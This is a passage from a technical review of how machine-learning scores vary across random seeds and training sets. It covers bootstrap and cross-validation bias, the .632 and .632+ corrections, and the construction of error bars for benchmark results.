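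They also measured the noise from tuning. For each of three search methods, they ran 20 independent searches of 200 settings, keeping the data and the other random choices fixed. The searches found different hyperparameters, and on average the resulting scores varied about as much as they did with new initial weights.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, reached the opposite ranking with a nested design. On three of their four tasks, they drew 25 resampled versions of the training set and trained 25 networks on each with different seeds; for ImageNet, they used 10 of each. All the networks made predictions for the same test items.

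They measured noise as the disagreement between networks' predicted probabilities, using entropy, which is zero when a prediction is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose one network gives an image a 90% chance of being a cat and another gives it 10%. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average, 50%, has an entropy of 0.69. The difference, 0.37, is the disagreement. If both networks predict 50%, the disagreement is zero, even though both predictions are uncertain. The total disagreement on an item divides exactly into a part between seeds and a part between training sets, much as variance does.

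Jain and Bates then fitted a line through all the test items to find how large the data part was as a fraction of the seed part:

| Task | Training examples | Data part ÷ seed part, random weights | Data part ÷ seed part, ordinary bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 | not reported |
| AG News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
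| Skin lesion images | 900 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The main experiments used a variant of the bootstrap that gives every training example a random positive weight, so no example is left out. In an ordinary bootstrap the weights are whole numbers, and 36.8% of them are zero. Jain and Bates reran three tasks with the ordinary bootstrap to check whether the choice mattered. The data part grew on CIFAR-10 and AG News, as expected when examples are dropped, and shrank slightly on the skin images. It stayed smaller than the seed part on all three tasks.

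The true ratios are probably somewhat lower, because Jain and Bates averaged over the seeds without subtracting the seed noise that remains in the average of 25 networks. If disagreement behaves like variance, this inflates each ratio by about 1/25, or 1/10 for ImageNet. Correcting for it would give about 0.07, 0.20, 0.33 and 0.62 in the random-weights column.

The amount of training data doesn't explain the differences between tasks. When Jain and Bates cut CIFAR-10 to 25% and 5% (2,500) of its images, the ratio rose from 0.11 to 0.22 and 0.21, still far below the 0.66 for skin lesions. The differences may depend more on how much the networks disagree from seed to seed. Averaging the predictions of 25 networks raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83% to 89%, and averaging 10 raised it on ImageNet from 55% to 59%. Averaging didn't visibly improve accuracy on the news articles or skin images.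 For the skin images, Jain and Bates trained only a small network on features from an existing one, so the seed has less influence.

Studies of regression, in which networks predict numbers, also disagree. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, found that training randomness was larger than training-data noise for most inputs. Sluijterman and colleagues found that the noise from finite data was a significant part of the uncertainty, and that varying only the networks' seeds did not capture it. They isolated this noise by returning each trained network to a saved state from late in training and repeating the last stretch with newly simulated target values. A network already near a solution tends to stay near it, so the change in its predictions mainly reflects the change in the data. The method takes a fraction of the compute of full retraining, but it needs an explicit model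 of the noise in the targets.

### What each study held fixed

The rankings conflict much less once one considers which test items each run used. When Bouthillier and colleagues bootstrapped the data, each run got new test items as well as a new training set, but when they changed the initial weights, all 200 runs used the same test items. Their data variance therefore included all of the test-sampling noise, p(1 − p)/m, while their weight variance included only the E[ q(1 − q) ]/m part of it.

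For the three classification tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues compared the standard deviation from bootstrapping with the one predicted by the binomial formula. The two nearly matched, and the team concluded that the size of the test set explains most of the variance from data sampling. So "data" was the largest source of variance mainly because the test data changed, and the experiment shows little about the effect of the training data.

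The finding about initial weights fits the same explanation. If a procedure's models were all equally good, calibrated two-class models with a 10% error would have a variance of 0.05/m between seeds on a fixed test set and 0.09/m with new test items, a ratio of 0.56. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment the ratio was about 0.4. Bouthillier and colleagues' "generally less than half" is about what one would see if neither the seeds nor the training sets made any real difference to model quality.

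The models' true accuracies can differ somewhat even when the spread of scores nearly matches the binomial formula. If the observed standard deviation were 5% above the binomial one, the true accuracies could have a standard deviation about a third as large as the test-sampling noise. With 277 test items and 80% accuracy, that would be 0.8 points, enough to matter in many comparisons.

Fixing the seed doesn't hold training randomness constant when the data changes. Jordan trained pairs of networks from the same seed but multiplied one weight in one network of each pair by 1.001 before training. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. A new bootstrap sample is a far larger change, so each of Bouthillier and colleagues' data runs in effect had a new seed as well.

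This sensitivity explains why they warn against adding the variances from separate sources, and why the sources overlapped in Dufour and colleagues' image generators. In Jordan's long training runs, changing only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, and changing the weights, data order and image augmentation together gave 0.160. A nested design averages over seeds before it compares training sets, which avoids the problem.

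Jain and Bates had no test-sampling noise, because their networks all predicted the same items. But they measured individual predictions, and a benchmark score is an average over thousands of predictions. Disagreements in different directions cancel in the average, so the largest source of noise in the predictions need not be the largest source of noise in the scores.

Suppose the seeds contribute a variance of 0.02 to the error on each item, independently from item to item, and the training sets contribute only 0.002. On 1,000 test items, the seeds give the score a standard deviation of 0.45 points. Now suppose that the effects of the training set on different items have a correlation of 0.05. This would happen if, say, a bootstrap sample contained few emails from banks, so that the model did slightly worse on all such emails. The standard deviation from the training sets would then be

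√( 0.002 × (1/1,000 + 0.05) ) = 0.010, or 1.0 point

The training sets would contribute a tenth as much noise as the seeds to each prediction but more than twice as much to the spread of scores. With more test items, the seeds' contribution to the spread would shrink towards zero, while the training sets' would hardly change. Jordan's results suggest that seed effects are close to independent across items in well-trained networks. Neither Jordan nor Jain and Bates measured whether the same is true of training-set effects.

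### An experiment that would settle it

It is still unknown how much of the variation in true error comes from the training set and how much from the seed. A nested design can separate the two if the test set is large enough to make the effect of the coin-toss items negligible. Eve and colleagues used part of a collection of 650,000 Yelp reviews to find their models' true errors. At 60% accuracy, a test on 500,000 reviews would have a standard error of 0.07 percentage points.

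A researcher could draw one dataset of a few thousand reviews, take 25 bootstrap samples from it, and fine-tune a model on each with four different seeds. Scoring the 100 models on the spare reviews would let her estimate the variance due to the bootstrap sample and the variance due to the seed. She could then repeat the experiment with 25 new datasets of the same size instead of the bootstrap samples, for another 100 runs. Comparing the two experiments would show whether bootstrap samples produce the same training-data noise as new datasets, or whether their duplicates and missing examples change it.

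It would take less compute to start with the networks that Jain and Bates trained. If they kept the predictions, they could count each network's errors and compute the variances without training anything. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test images, they would also need to apply Jordan's correction between training sets as well as between seeds, because a training set, like a seed, can change which items a model gets wrong without changing how many.

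The answer would affect how people use their compute. If the choice of training set had little effect on scores, a researcher could learn nearly as much from one training set, a few seeds and a very large test set as from bootstrapping the training data. If it had a larger effect than the seed, running more seeds on a fixed training set could not replace redrawing the data.

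## How biased bootstrap scores are, and the .632 corrections

The average of bootstrap scores can be biased in either direction. Out-of-bag scores usually make a procedure look slightly worse than it is, because each model trains on fewer distinct examples than the full dataset contains. If copies of training examples get into the test set, the scores look better than they should, often by a larger margin. In 1983 Efron proposed the .632 estimator to correct the pessimism of out-of-bag scores, but other researchers soon found datasets on which it overcorrected badly.

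### The cost of training on fewer examples

A *learning curve* shows how a procedure's expected error changes with the size of its training set. Suppose that the error on junk email is

0.10 + 1/√n

The error is 13.2% when the model is trained on all 1,000 emails and 14.0% when it is trained on the 632 distinct emails in a typical bootstrap sample, so the out-of-bag scores overstate the error by about 0.8 points on average.

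For many methods the repeats widen the gap. One example is a classifier that relies on averages, such as the average length of a junk email. If single lengths have variance σ², the average over n emails has variance σ²/n. Redrawing the emails with replacement adds nearly another σ²/n, so the total is about 2σ²/n, the same as for a plain average of n/2 emails. Efron and Tibshirani similarly report, from Efron's 1983 calculations, that for error rates in general the average out-of-bag error agrees closely with half-sample cross-validation, in which each model trains on a random half of the data. On the example curve, training on 500 emails gives an error of 14.5%, so the bias is 1.3 points. Repeats don't affect a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest example, so its effective training size is 632 emails.

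The bias depends on how steep the curve still is at the size of the dataset. For the same curve, the error is too high by these amounts:

| Examples in the dataset | True error | Training on 63.2% of them | Training on half | Ten-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.1% | 3.6 points | 5.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 13.2% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 10.3% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

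Cross-validation has the same kind of bias in a milder form, because its models train on 90% of the data.

*A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (Kohavi, 1995) found that the accuracy of naive Bayes on a vehicle dataset fell by more than four points as the training set grew. In such a case, the out-of-bag score would be too optimistic.

A bias that lowers every method's score equally doesn't change their ranking. Raschka gives the example of three models with 75%, 70% and 65% accuracy, which keep their order if each loses ten points. But methods with different learning curves lose different amounts, which can change the ranking. Suppose method A has the error curve above, and method B has an error of 0.13 + 0.1/√n, which is nearly flat. With 1,000 training examples, A's error is 0.15 percentage points lower. With 632, B's is 0.6 points lower,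 so an out-of-bag comparison would rank B first however many replicates it used. This mostly affects comparisons between simple and flexible methods, since flexible methods tend to gain more from extra data.

### Copies and near-copies in the test set

Testing a model on its own training examples causes the opposite bias. The simplest way to do this is to train on a bootstrap sample and test on the whole original dataset, 63.2% of which the model has already seen. A classifier that memorises its training data makes mistakes only on the other 36.8%, so a 20% error rate on unseen examples would be measured as 7.4%.

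A less obvious way to test on training data is to resample first and split afterwards. If 1,000 redrawn emails are split 80/20, about 55% of the test draws have an exact copy in the training set. The memorising classifier would get all these copies right, so its 20% error would look like 9%. The same overlap occurs when a researcher takes validation examples from inside a bootstrap sample. Taking the test set from the out-of-bag emails removes the problem.

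The same overlap between training and test data can occur without bootstrapping. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 emails are junk, and the researcher puts nine copies of each junk email in the dataset to balance the classes. If she then splits the enlarged dataset 80/20 at random, a junk email in the test set will also have a copy in the training set unless its other eight copies all land in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2⁸, or one in 400,000. To avoid this, she should split the data before copying any emails.

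Out-of-bag testing keeps exact copies apart, but it does nothing about examples that merely resemble each other. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 questions, ten about each of 100 documents, and a bootstrap sample leaves out one of the questions. The chance that it also leaves out the other nine about the same document is

(1 − 9/999)^1,000 = 0.00012

or about one in 8,500. Practically every test question therefore has a relative in the training set. A model that has learned the names and facts in a document will do better on its remaining questions than on questions about a new one. Several scans of one patient or several sentences from one author cause the same trouble.

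The remedy is to resample groups. The researcher draws 100 documents with replacement, trains on all their questions, and tests on the questions about the roughly 37 documents she did not draw. The scores will be lower, and they will vary more because the test set now amounts to about 37 independent units instead of 368. If people will only ask the model further questions about the same 100 documents, resampling single questions imitates that use better, but if they will bring their own documents, only the grouped version estimates the right error.

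Preparing the data can leak labels too. Suppose one feature is the sender of the email, and the researcher replaces each sender's name with the share of that sender's emails that are junk. If she computes the shares from all 1,000 emails before resampling, a sender who appears only once gets a share of 0 or 1, which is the email's label, so the features of an out-of-bag email can reveal its label. *Out of (the) bag*, a 2024 paper on random forests, examines how encoding categorical features in this way affects out-of-bag samples. Choosing the most useful features on the whole dataset also leaks labels. Both steps belong to the training procedure, so she has to repeat them in every replicate, using only the examples drawn for training.

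### Balanced classes and lopsided samples

Out-of-bag scores can also be too pessimistic for a reason unrelated to the learning curve. Suppose a dataset has 20 examples, ten from each of two classes, and its features carry no information. Every classifier then has 50% accuracy on new data, including one that always predicts whichever class is more common in its training set.

If a bootstrap sample leaves out an example of class 1, all 20 draws came from the other 19 examples, nine of class 1 and ten of class 2. Class 2 is therefore more likely to be the majority, and the classifier gets the left-out example wrong about 59% of the time. With 1,000 examples, it is wrong about 51% of the time.

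Kohavi shows an extreme form of this with cross-validation. The iris dataset has 50 flowers from each of three species, so a classifier that always predicts the most common species should be right a third of the time. With random splits of two thirds for training and one third for testing, it averaged 21.7%. Under leave-one-out cross-validation it scored zero, because removing a flower always makes its species the least common in the training set.

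Few people would use such a classifier, but decision trees also tend to favour the class that is more common in their training data. *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error* (Janitza and Hornung, 2018) studies how this affects the error estimate that a random forest computes from the examples left out of each tree's training data. If each tree that votes on a left-out example leans slightly towards the wrong class, the forest's vote is wrong much more often than any single tree is.

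The simulations used datasets of 20, 100 and 1,000 examples with 10, 100 or 1,000 features, grew forests of 1,000 trees, and repeated each setting 500 times. With 20 examples in two equal classes and 1,000 uninformative features, the out-of-bag error was 10 to 30 percentage points above the true error of 50%, depending on how many features each split could choose from. With 1,000 examples and ten features, there was no bias. When some features were informative, the bias was smaller, and it disappeared with 100 examples.

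They then drew small training sets, mostly of 20 examples, from six versions of real genomic datasets with 2,000 to 7,129 features. The out-of-bag error was about five points too high. Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation was just as wrong in the simulations and worse on three of the genomic datasets.

Janitza and Hornung recommend stratified sampling, so that every tree is trained on the classes in their original proportions. This brought both estimates close to the true error, apart from small differences on two of the genomic datasets and in some simulations. Even without stratification, the bias was much smaller when one class made up only 30% of the data, and it nearly disappeared when that class made up one sixth, because a few draws more or less do not change which class is in the majority.

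Each tree used 63.2% of the examples, drawn without replacement, so duplicates did not affect these results. A researcher who bootstraps a whole training procedure averages her replicates' scores rather than taking a vote of their predictions, which should keep the bias closer to the 59% in the example, though stratifying still has no drawback.

### Efron's .632 estimator

Efron's correction combines two error rates that are wrong in opposite directions. The apparent error is too low, because the model has seen the examples. The out-of-bag error is too high, because the models have seen too few. The *.632 estimator* is a weighted average of the two:

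.632 estimate = 0.368 × apparent error + 0.632 × out-of-bag error

The out-of-bag error here is the leave-one-out bootstrap, which averages by example. The apparent error takes one additional training run, on the full dataset.

The weights look as if they came straight from the share of distinct examples in a bootstrap sample, but they need an argument. Efron and Tibshirani retell the one that Efron gave, which concerns how far a new example lies from the training data. Draw a neighbourhood around each training example that contains a share Δ of the population. The distance from a new example to the training set is the smallest Δ at which one of the neighbourhoods includes it. The rest takes five steps:

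1. With n training examples, the chance that a new example lies further than Δ from all of them is about (1 − Δ)ⁿ, or e^(−nΔ). The average distance is therefore about 1/n.
2. A bootstrap sample has only 0.632n distinct examples, so the average distance to an out-of-bag example is about 1/(0.632n).
3. Suppose that error rises in a straight line with distance. At distance zero it is the apparent error, a, and at distance Δ it is a + cΔ.
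4. The procedure's expected error is then a + c/n, and the out-of-bag error, b, is a + c/(0.632n).
5. It follows that c/n = 0.632 × (b − a), so the expected error is a + 0.632 × (b − a), which is 0.368a + 0.632b.

If a model's apparent error is 5% and its out-of-bag error is 15%, the .632 estimate is 11.3%.

Efron and Tibshirani call the distance argument rough, and its weakest step is assuming a straight line. For a classifier that memorises its training data, a is zero, so the line implies that the error is c/n and that ten times as much data would cut it to a tenth. Real errors rarely fall that fast, because some examples remain hard however much data there is.

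In the junk-email example, the true error with 1,000 emails was 13.2% and the out-of-bag error, ignoring the effect of repeats, was 14.0%. If the classifier memorises its training data, its apparent error is zero and the .632 estimate is 0.632 × 14.0 = 8.8%. The correction then replaces an overestimate of 0.8 points with an underestimate of more than 4 points. The .632 estimate would be right if the apparent error were 11.8%, which is plausible for a simple linear classifier.

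The standard counterexample, which Efron and Tibshirani credit to a 1984 book by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone, uses labels that are coin tosses. No classifier can do better than 50% on new examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier still has an apparent error of zero, and its out-of-bag error is 50%, so the .632 estimate is

0.368 × 0 + 0.632 × 0.5 = 0.316

Kohavi gives the same example in terms of accuracy, where the .632 estimate is 68.4% for a classifier that guesses on new data. He adds that any classifier could be given a memory of its training examples, so that it answers them all correctly or all incorrectly. This would not change its behaviour on new data, but could move the .632 estimate by up to 36.8 points.

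### The .632+ version

Efron and Tibshirani's 1997 paper was an answer to this problem. They replaced the straight line with a curve that starts at the apparent error and levels off at a ceiling, g. The ceiling is the *no-information error rate*, which is the error the classifier would have if the features and the labels were unrelated. To estimate it, one compares every prediction with every label in the dataset, whether or not they belong to the same example. For two classes this gives

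g = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

where p is the share of examples in class 1 and q is the share of predictions for class 1. If 30% of the emails are junk and the classifier labels 20% of them as junk, g is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

The error at distance Δ is now g − (g − a) × e^(−cΔ). Averaging it over the distances from steps 1 and 2, and writing t for c/n, gives

(expected error − a) / (g − a) = t / (1 + t)

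(b − a) / (g − a) = t / (0.632 + t)

The quantity on the left of the second line is the *relative overfitting rate*, R. It is 0 if the out-of-bag error is no higher than the apparent error, and 1 if the classifier does no better on left-out examples than it would without any information. The researcher can calculate R from a, b and g, solve the second line for t, and put t into the first. The result is

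.632+ estimate = (1 − w) × a + w × b, with w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 × R)

The weight is 0.632 at R = 0, as before. At R = 1 it is 1, and the estimate equals the out-of-bag error. For the memorising classifier on random labels, a = 0 and b = g = 0.5, so R = 1 and the .632+ estimate is 0.5, which is correct. For the model with an apparent error of 5% and an out-of-bag error of 15%, with g at 0.5, R is 0.22, w is 0.69 and the estimate is 11.9%.

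On real samples, .632+ only partly corrects the bias. In small datasets b sometimes exceeds g by chance, which would push R above 1, so Efron and Tibshirani cap b at g. The cap lowers the high estimates but doesn't raise the low ones. For example, suppose two random-label datasets have out-of-bag errors of 0.6 and 0.4, with g at 0.5. The first estimate is capped at 0.5. For the second, R is 0.8 and w is 0.90, which gives 0.36. The estimates average 0.43, although the out-of-bag errors average 0.5. In the simulations, .632+ averaged 0.413 with 14 random-label examples and 0.439 with 20.

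Both corrections apply to an average and can distort the distribution of scores. Raschka's version of the .632 formula combines training and out-of-bag accuracy within each bootstrap round. If a classifier memorises its training data, its training accuracy is always 100%, so each corrected score is 0.632 times the out-of-bag accuracy plus a constant. The corrected scores therefore have a standard deviation 37% smaller than the raw ones, even though the procedure and the data are no less variable.

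### What the comparisons found

Efron and Tibshirani tested both corrections in the same 24 experiments that showed the benefit of smoothing. Nineteen used simulated data, and five used small samples from three real datasets about vehicles, breast cancer and soybean diseases. The classifiers were linear and quadratic discriminants (which draw straight and curved boundaries between classes), nearest-neighbour rules and decision trees. Labels were random in seven of the experiments. They measured each correction by its RMS error, the square root of the average squared difference between the estimate for a dataset and the true error of the model trained on that dataset. RMS error includes both bias and variance.

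With 50 bootstrap samples, .632+ had a lower RMS error than leave-one-out cross-validation, with a median ratio of 0.78 across experiments. The ratio was 0.72 for estimating the procedure's expected error. Efron and Tibshirani acknowledge that the cap at g produced part of the gain, especially with random labels.

Their detailed results for the nearest-neighbour classifier are less flattering to the correction. These are for 20 training examples with two features, in percent:

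| Estimator | Weak signal: average | Weak signal: RMS error | Random labels: average | Random labels: RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 41.8 | | 50.0 | |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 41.9 | 12.3 | 51.3 | 13.6 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated 10 times | 42.0 | 11.0 | 50.9 | 11.7 |
| Out-of-bag error, uncorrected | 42.4 | 9.5 | 50.7 | 9.7 |
| .632 | 26.8 | 16.2 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
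| .632+ | 38.0 | 9.9 | 43.9 | 9.2 |

The uncorrected out-of-bag error had almost no bias here, because this classifier's learning curve is nearly flat at 20 examples. The .632+ correction introduced a bias and left the RMS error about the same. Most of the bootstrap's advantage over cross-validation came from smoothing, which the uncorrected error already has. Repeating five-fold cross-validation ten times, which takes 50 training runs, the same number as the bootstrap, removed some of that advantage.

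The optimism correction, another bootstrap method, did even worse. For each bootstrap model, it measures how much higher the model's error is on the original dataset than on its own training sample, then adds the average difference to the apparent error. The original dataset contains the model's training examples, so the method misses most of the overfitting. Its error estimate averaged 18.0% on the random labels.

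Efron and Tibshirani say that Kohavi's study, published two years earlier, renewed their interest in the subject. Kohavi ran the decision-tree program C4.5 and naive Bayes more than half a million times on six real datasets and one with random labels. He took small samples from each dataset, at sizes where the learning curve was still sloping, and estimated the accuracy from each sample. He used the examples outside the sample to get a good approximation of the true accuracy.

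In Kohavi's experiments, two-fold and five-fold cross-validation were too pessimistic, ten-fold was reasonably good and twenty-fold was almost unbiased. The .632 bootstrap varied little from sample to sample, and on three of the datasets it was almost unbiased with both algorithms. But it was too optimistic by 9.8 points for decision trees on the vehicle data, and it failed with both algorithms on the random labels. Kohavi recommended stratified ten-fold cross-validation for choosing between models. His results are evidence against only the original .632 weights, because he did not report the uncorrected out-of-bag error and .632+ did not yet exist.

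Other researchers found the same pattern. *Estimating the Accuracy of Learned Concepts* (Bailey and Elkan, 1993) used a program that learns logical rules from artificial data. Its results contradicted the statisticians' preference for .632. Kohavi reports that cross-validation had little bias but high variability in that study, while .632 had low variability but a large bias. Martin and Hirschberg (1996) found that .632 was unbiased for linear discriminants but biased for nearest neighbours, and they judged cross-validation with ten or more folds the best approach.

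The rise of gene-expression studies, with thousands of features and a few dozen patients, renewed the argument. In 2004 Ulisses Braga-Neto and Edward Dougherty compared the estimators on simulated and breast-cancer data, using linear discriminants, three-nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees. Cross-validation estimates had little bias but varied so much that a single estimate from a small sample was unreliable. Bootstrap estimates varied less, but they needed more computation and were often more biased.

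*Prediction error estimation*, a 2005 study by Molinaro and colleagues, added feature selection from thousands of candidates. In small samples, the apparent error and the error from a single split were seriously biased. Leave-one-out cross-validation, ten-fold cross-validation and .632+ had the smallest bias for diagonal discriminant analysis, a simple classifier that treats the features as uncorrelated. But .632+ was quite biased when a small sample contained a strong signal.

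In *Estimating classification error rate*, Kim (2009) objected that many comparisons were unfair because a bootstrap estimate takes much more computation than one round of cross-validation. Kim therefore gave .632+ and repeated ten-fold cross-validation about the same number of training runs. Repeated cross-validation did better for classifiers that adapt closely to their training data. Evidence like this underlies the consensus in favour of repeated ten-fold cross-validation that Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues report.

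Shakhnarovich, El-Yaniv and Baram modify the bootstrap sample itself by adding a little random noise to each redrawn example, so that the training set contains similar examples instead of exact copies. They report that their estimators consistently outperformed both cross-validation and .632+. The method needs features for which a small random change makes sense, so it can't be applied directly to most text.

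### Choosing an estimate

On the example curve, the out-of-bag score is pessimistic by several points with 50 examples and by about a tenth of a point with 100,000. With 50 emails and a true error of 24%, even a test on 50 fresh emails would have a standard deviation of six points, so an estimator with a bias of a few points can still be better on average if it varies less. Efron and Tibshirani's experiments, where the bootstrap did best, used similarly small training sets of 14 to 100 examples. With thousands of examples, the variance is small enough for the biases of .632 to dominate.

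Whether a correction helps depends on how much the classifier overfits. When a linear classifier has many more training examples than features, its apparent error is close to its true error, and both .632 and .632+ make a small adjustment in the right direction. For a classifier that memorises its training data, .632 is safe only if the classifier's true error falls in proportion to 1/n.

The .632+ version also depends on the strength of the signal. The weight it gives the out-of-bag error approaches 1 only as that error approaches the no-information rate. With two balanced classes and a classifier that memorises its training data, it reduces an out-of-bag error of 40% to 36%, a cut of a tenth, and one of 5% to 3.3%, a cut of a third. On easier problems, .632+ is therefore closer to the original .632 and shares more of its optimism, which fits the bias that Molinaro and colleagues found with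 strong signals.

Comparisons between methods can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a random forest has an out-of-bag error of 14% and logistic regression has 12.5%, with balanced classes. Forests of fully grown trees get nearly all of their own training examples right, so take the forest's apparent error as zero, and let logistic regression's be 11%. The estimates are then

| Estimate | Random forest | Logistic regression |
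|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bag error | 14.0% | 12.5% |
| .632 | 8.8% | 11.9% |
| .632+ | 9.9% | 12.0% |

Both corrections reverse the ranking and put the forest two or three points ahead, mostly because it memorises its training data. The forest might be better when trained on the full dataset, if its learning curve is steep enough, but its apparent error is no evidence of that. The uncorrected out-of-bag scores are safer for comparing methods that overfit to different degrees, and repeated ten-fold cross-validation is safer still if the learning curves may cross.

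A researcher can also try to measure the slope of the learning curve. Efron and Tibshirani did this by resampling from their bootstrap samples, which left about 50.2% of the original examples in each second-level sample. They then drew a straight line through the errors at 50.2% and 63.2% and extended it to 100%:

estimate = 3.83 × (error at 63.2%) − 2.83 × (error at 50.2%)

This extrapolation removed most of the bias in several experiments, but the large multipliers also magnified the noise. For the nearest-neighbour classifier with 20 examples and a weak signal, the RMS error rose from 9.5 to 12.4 points, about the same as for leave-one-out cross-validation. Extrapolation is more promising with larger datasets because they have less noise to magnify, but they also have less bias to remove.

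Class balance is the easiest condition to deal with. On small datasets with equal or nearly equal classes and many weak features, the uncorrected out-of-bag error can be far too high, and so can the ordinary cross-validation error. Stratified sampling removes most of this bias from both. When one class is clearly larger, the bias is minor, but stratifying still ensures that the rare class appears in every training set in its usual proportion.

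## Whether the spread can serve as an error bar

Suppose a researcher bootstraps her training procedure 50 times on 1,000 emails, and the out-of-bag accuracies average 85% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. She could defend reporting the result as 85 ± 2.4, 85 ± 0.34 or 85 ± 2.3.

The 2.4 is the standard deviation of the replicate scores, or how far one more replicate would typically land from the average. More replicates would give a more precise estimate of it but would not shrink it. The 0.34 is the standard error of the mean, 2.4/√50, which is the typical distance between the average of these 50 scores and the average of infinitely many replicates on the same emails. The 2.3 is half the width of a 95% interval for the procedure's expected accuracy on emails from this source. Most readers want the 2.3, but they can't tell from a bare plus-or-minus sign which of the three they have.

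The 95% means that if many researchers each collected their own 1,000 emails and built an interval the same way, 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the method's *coverage*.

### How the interval shrinks to nothing

Many papers multiply the standard error of the mean by 1.96 and present the result as a 95% interval. The standard error is the standard deviation across replicates divided by the square root of the number of replicates, so anyone with enough compute can make this interval as narrow as they like without adding to the dataset of 1,000 emails.

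The interval's width depends on the covariance floor, which under Nadeau and Bengio's assumption is the sampling error of one test on 1,000 fresh emails, or 1.13 points at 85% accuracy. The standard error of the average over B replicates is therefore √(1.13² + 2.4²/B) points.

| Replicates | Half-width from 2.4/√B | Half-width needed | Coverage of the 2.4/√B interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points | 2.7 points | 73% |
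| 50 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 500 | 0.21 | 2.2 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 2.2 | 5% |

The extra compute makes the interval worse, but readers will trust 85 ± 0.07 the most. These figures also make the interval look better than it is, because they leave out the bias of the out-of-bag score.

The standard deviation of the replicates is a safer error bar, though only by accident. Under the same assumption, it is at least 1.31 times the standard error of the average when there are many replicates, so an interval of two standard deviations either way is too wide. But if these particular emails produce unusually good models, every replicate benefits, and the spread does not show it.

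### What σ²/k is the variance of

Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of their ideal estimator as σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of one score and k is the number of runs. They conclude that its squared error approaches zero as k grows. This is correct for the quantity they are estimating, the average score over all the ways of resampling one dataset. The formula does not apply to the expected error over fresh datasets, which they define separately.

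The distinction matters in their test for comparing two methods. In that test, a lead must exceed

1.645 × √( (σ_A² + σ_B²) / k )

to count as more than noise. If both methods have a standard deviation of 2.4 points and each gets 100 runs, the threshold is 0.56 points. A colleague who resampled the same 1,000 emails would probably confirm a lead of that size. A colleague with 1,000 other emails might not. If the two methods' results on an item have a correlation of 0.7, the true lead between their averages varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points.

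The same limit applies to their interval for P(A > B), the chance that method A outscores method B on a replicate. With thousands of pairs of scores, the interval narrows around the win rate for this one dataset. Bootstrap samples resemble fresh datasets closely enough to show how much single scores vary, but averaging over them adds no new data.

### Why one run cannot measure its own variance

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, trace the problem to the two jobs that every example does. When it is in the test set, its own loss enters the average. When it is in the training set, it helps to shape the models that predict everything else. To a first approximation, the variance of the cross-validated average is

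( σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ₀ ) / n

where σ_V² is the variance of an example's effect as a test item, σ_T² the variance of its effect as a training item, and γ₀ the covariance of the two effects. The usual standard error, which treats the held-out losses as independent, includes only σ_V².

The missing terms disappear when the model is trained to minimise the same smooth loss that the benchmark reports, as when logistic regression is scored by log loss. Models are rarely trained to optimise accuracy directly, so the terms need not disappear from benchmark scores. In a simulation with a simple smoothing method, scored by the squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, the missing terms made up 45% of the first-order variance. An interval that left them out would contain the true value about 85% of the time instead of 95%.

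The bootstrap also has slightly more variance because it tests some examples more often than others. With 50 replicates, the increase is about 3% of the floor if only σ_V² matters. The spread among replicates largely reflects this 3% and little of the rest, which is the part a reader would care about.

Could a cleverer formula recover the whole variance from the same scores? In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) proved that none can do so without bias for every source of data. Let σ² be the variance of one held-out loss, ω the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and γ the covariance of two losses in different folds. With m examples per fold, the average has variance

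( σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ ) / n

The obvious estimate is the sample variance of the K fold scores divided by K. On average, it underestimates the true value by exactly γ. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) notes that γ seems to fall in proportion to 1/n in simulations. The variance falls at the same rate, so the shortfall does not become negligible relative to the variance as more data is collected.

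The variance is E[average²] − θ², where θ is the expected error at that training size. The squared average is an unbiased estimate of the first term, but θ² needs one too. Multiplying two independent error estimates would give one, but each would need its own training set and at least one test example. In K-fold cross-validation, every training set takes up at least half of the data, so the dataset can't hold two separate training sets and their test examples. Bootstrap samples have the same problem because each contains about 63.2% of the examples.

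*A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) describes a way around this. The method averages over every possible subset of a given size, and in some cases the variance of that average has an unbiased estimator. By the argument above, a researcher with 1,000 emails would have to train on no more than 499, so she would get a sound error bar for the wrong training size. Eve and colleagues also point out that Bengio and Grandvalet's proof concerns a single run. Someone who can repeat the whole procedure on independent datasets can compute the variance of the results, though few researchers have enough data to do that.

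*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) reports the same impossibility for repeated random splits. Still, "unbiased for every source" is a strict demand, and an estimate whose bias fades as the data grow would be good enough. Two papers from 2020 give intervals whose coverage provably approaches 95%, one by Austern and Zhou and the other by Bayle and colleagues. Both are limited in what they cover:

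- Austern and Zhou's K-fold interval is for the expected error with the smaller training size, such as 800 emails out of 1,000. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues argue that the published formula lacks a factor of 1/√2, which would explain why Bates and colleagues found the intervals about 1.4 times too wide.
- Bayle and colleagues' interval is for the average true error of the K models that the researcher happened to train.

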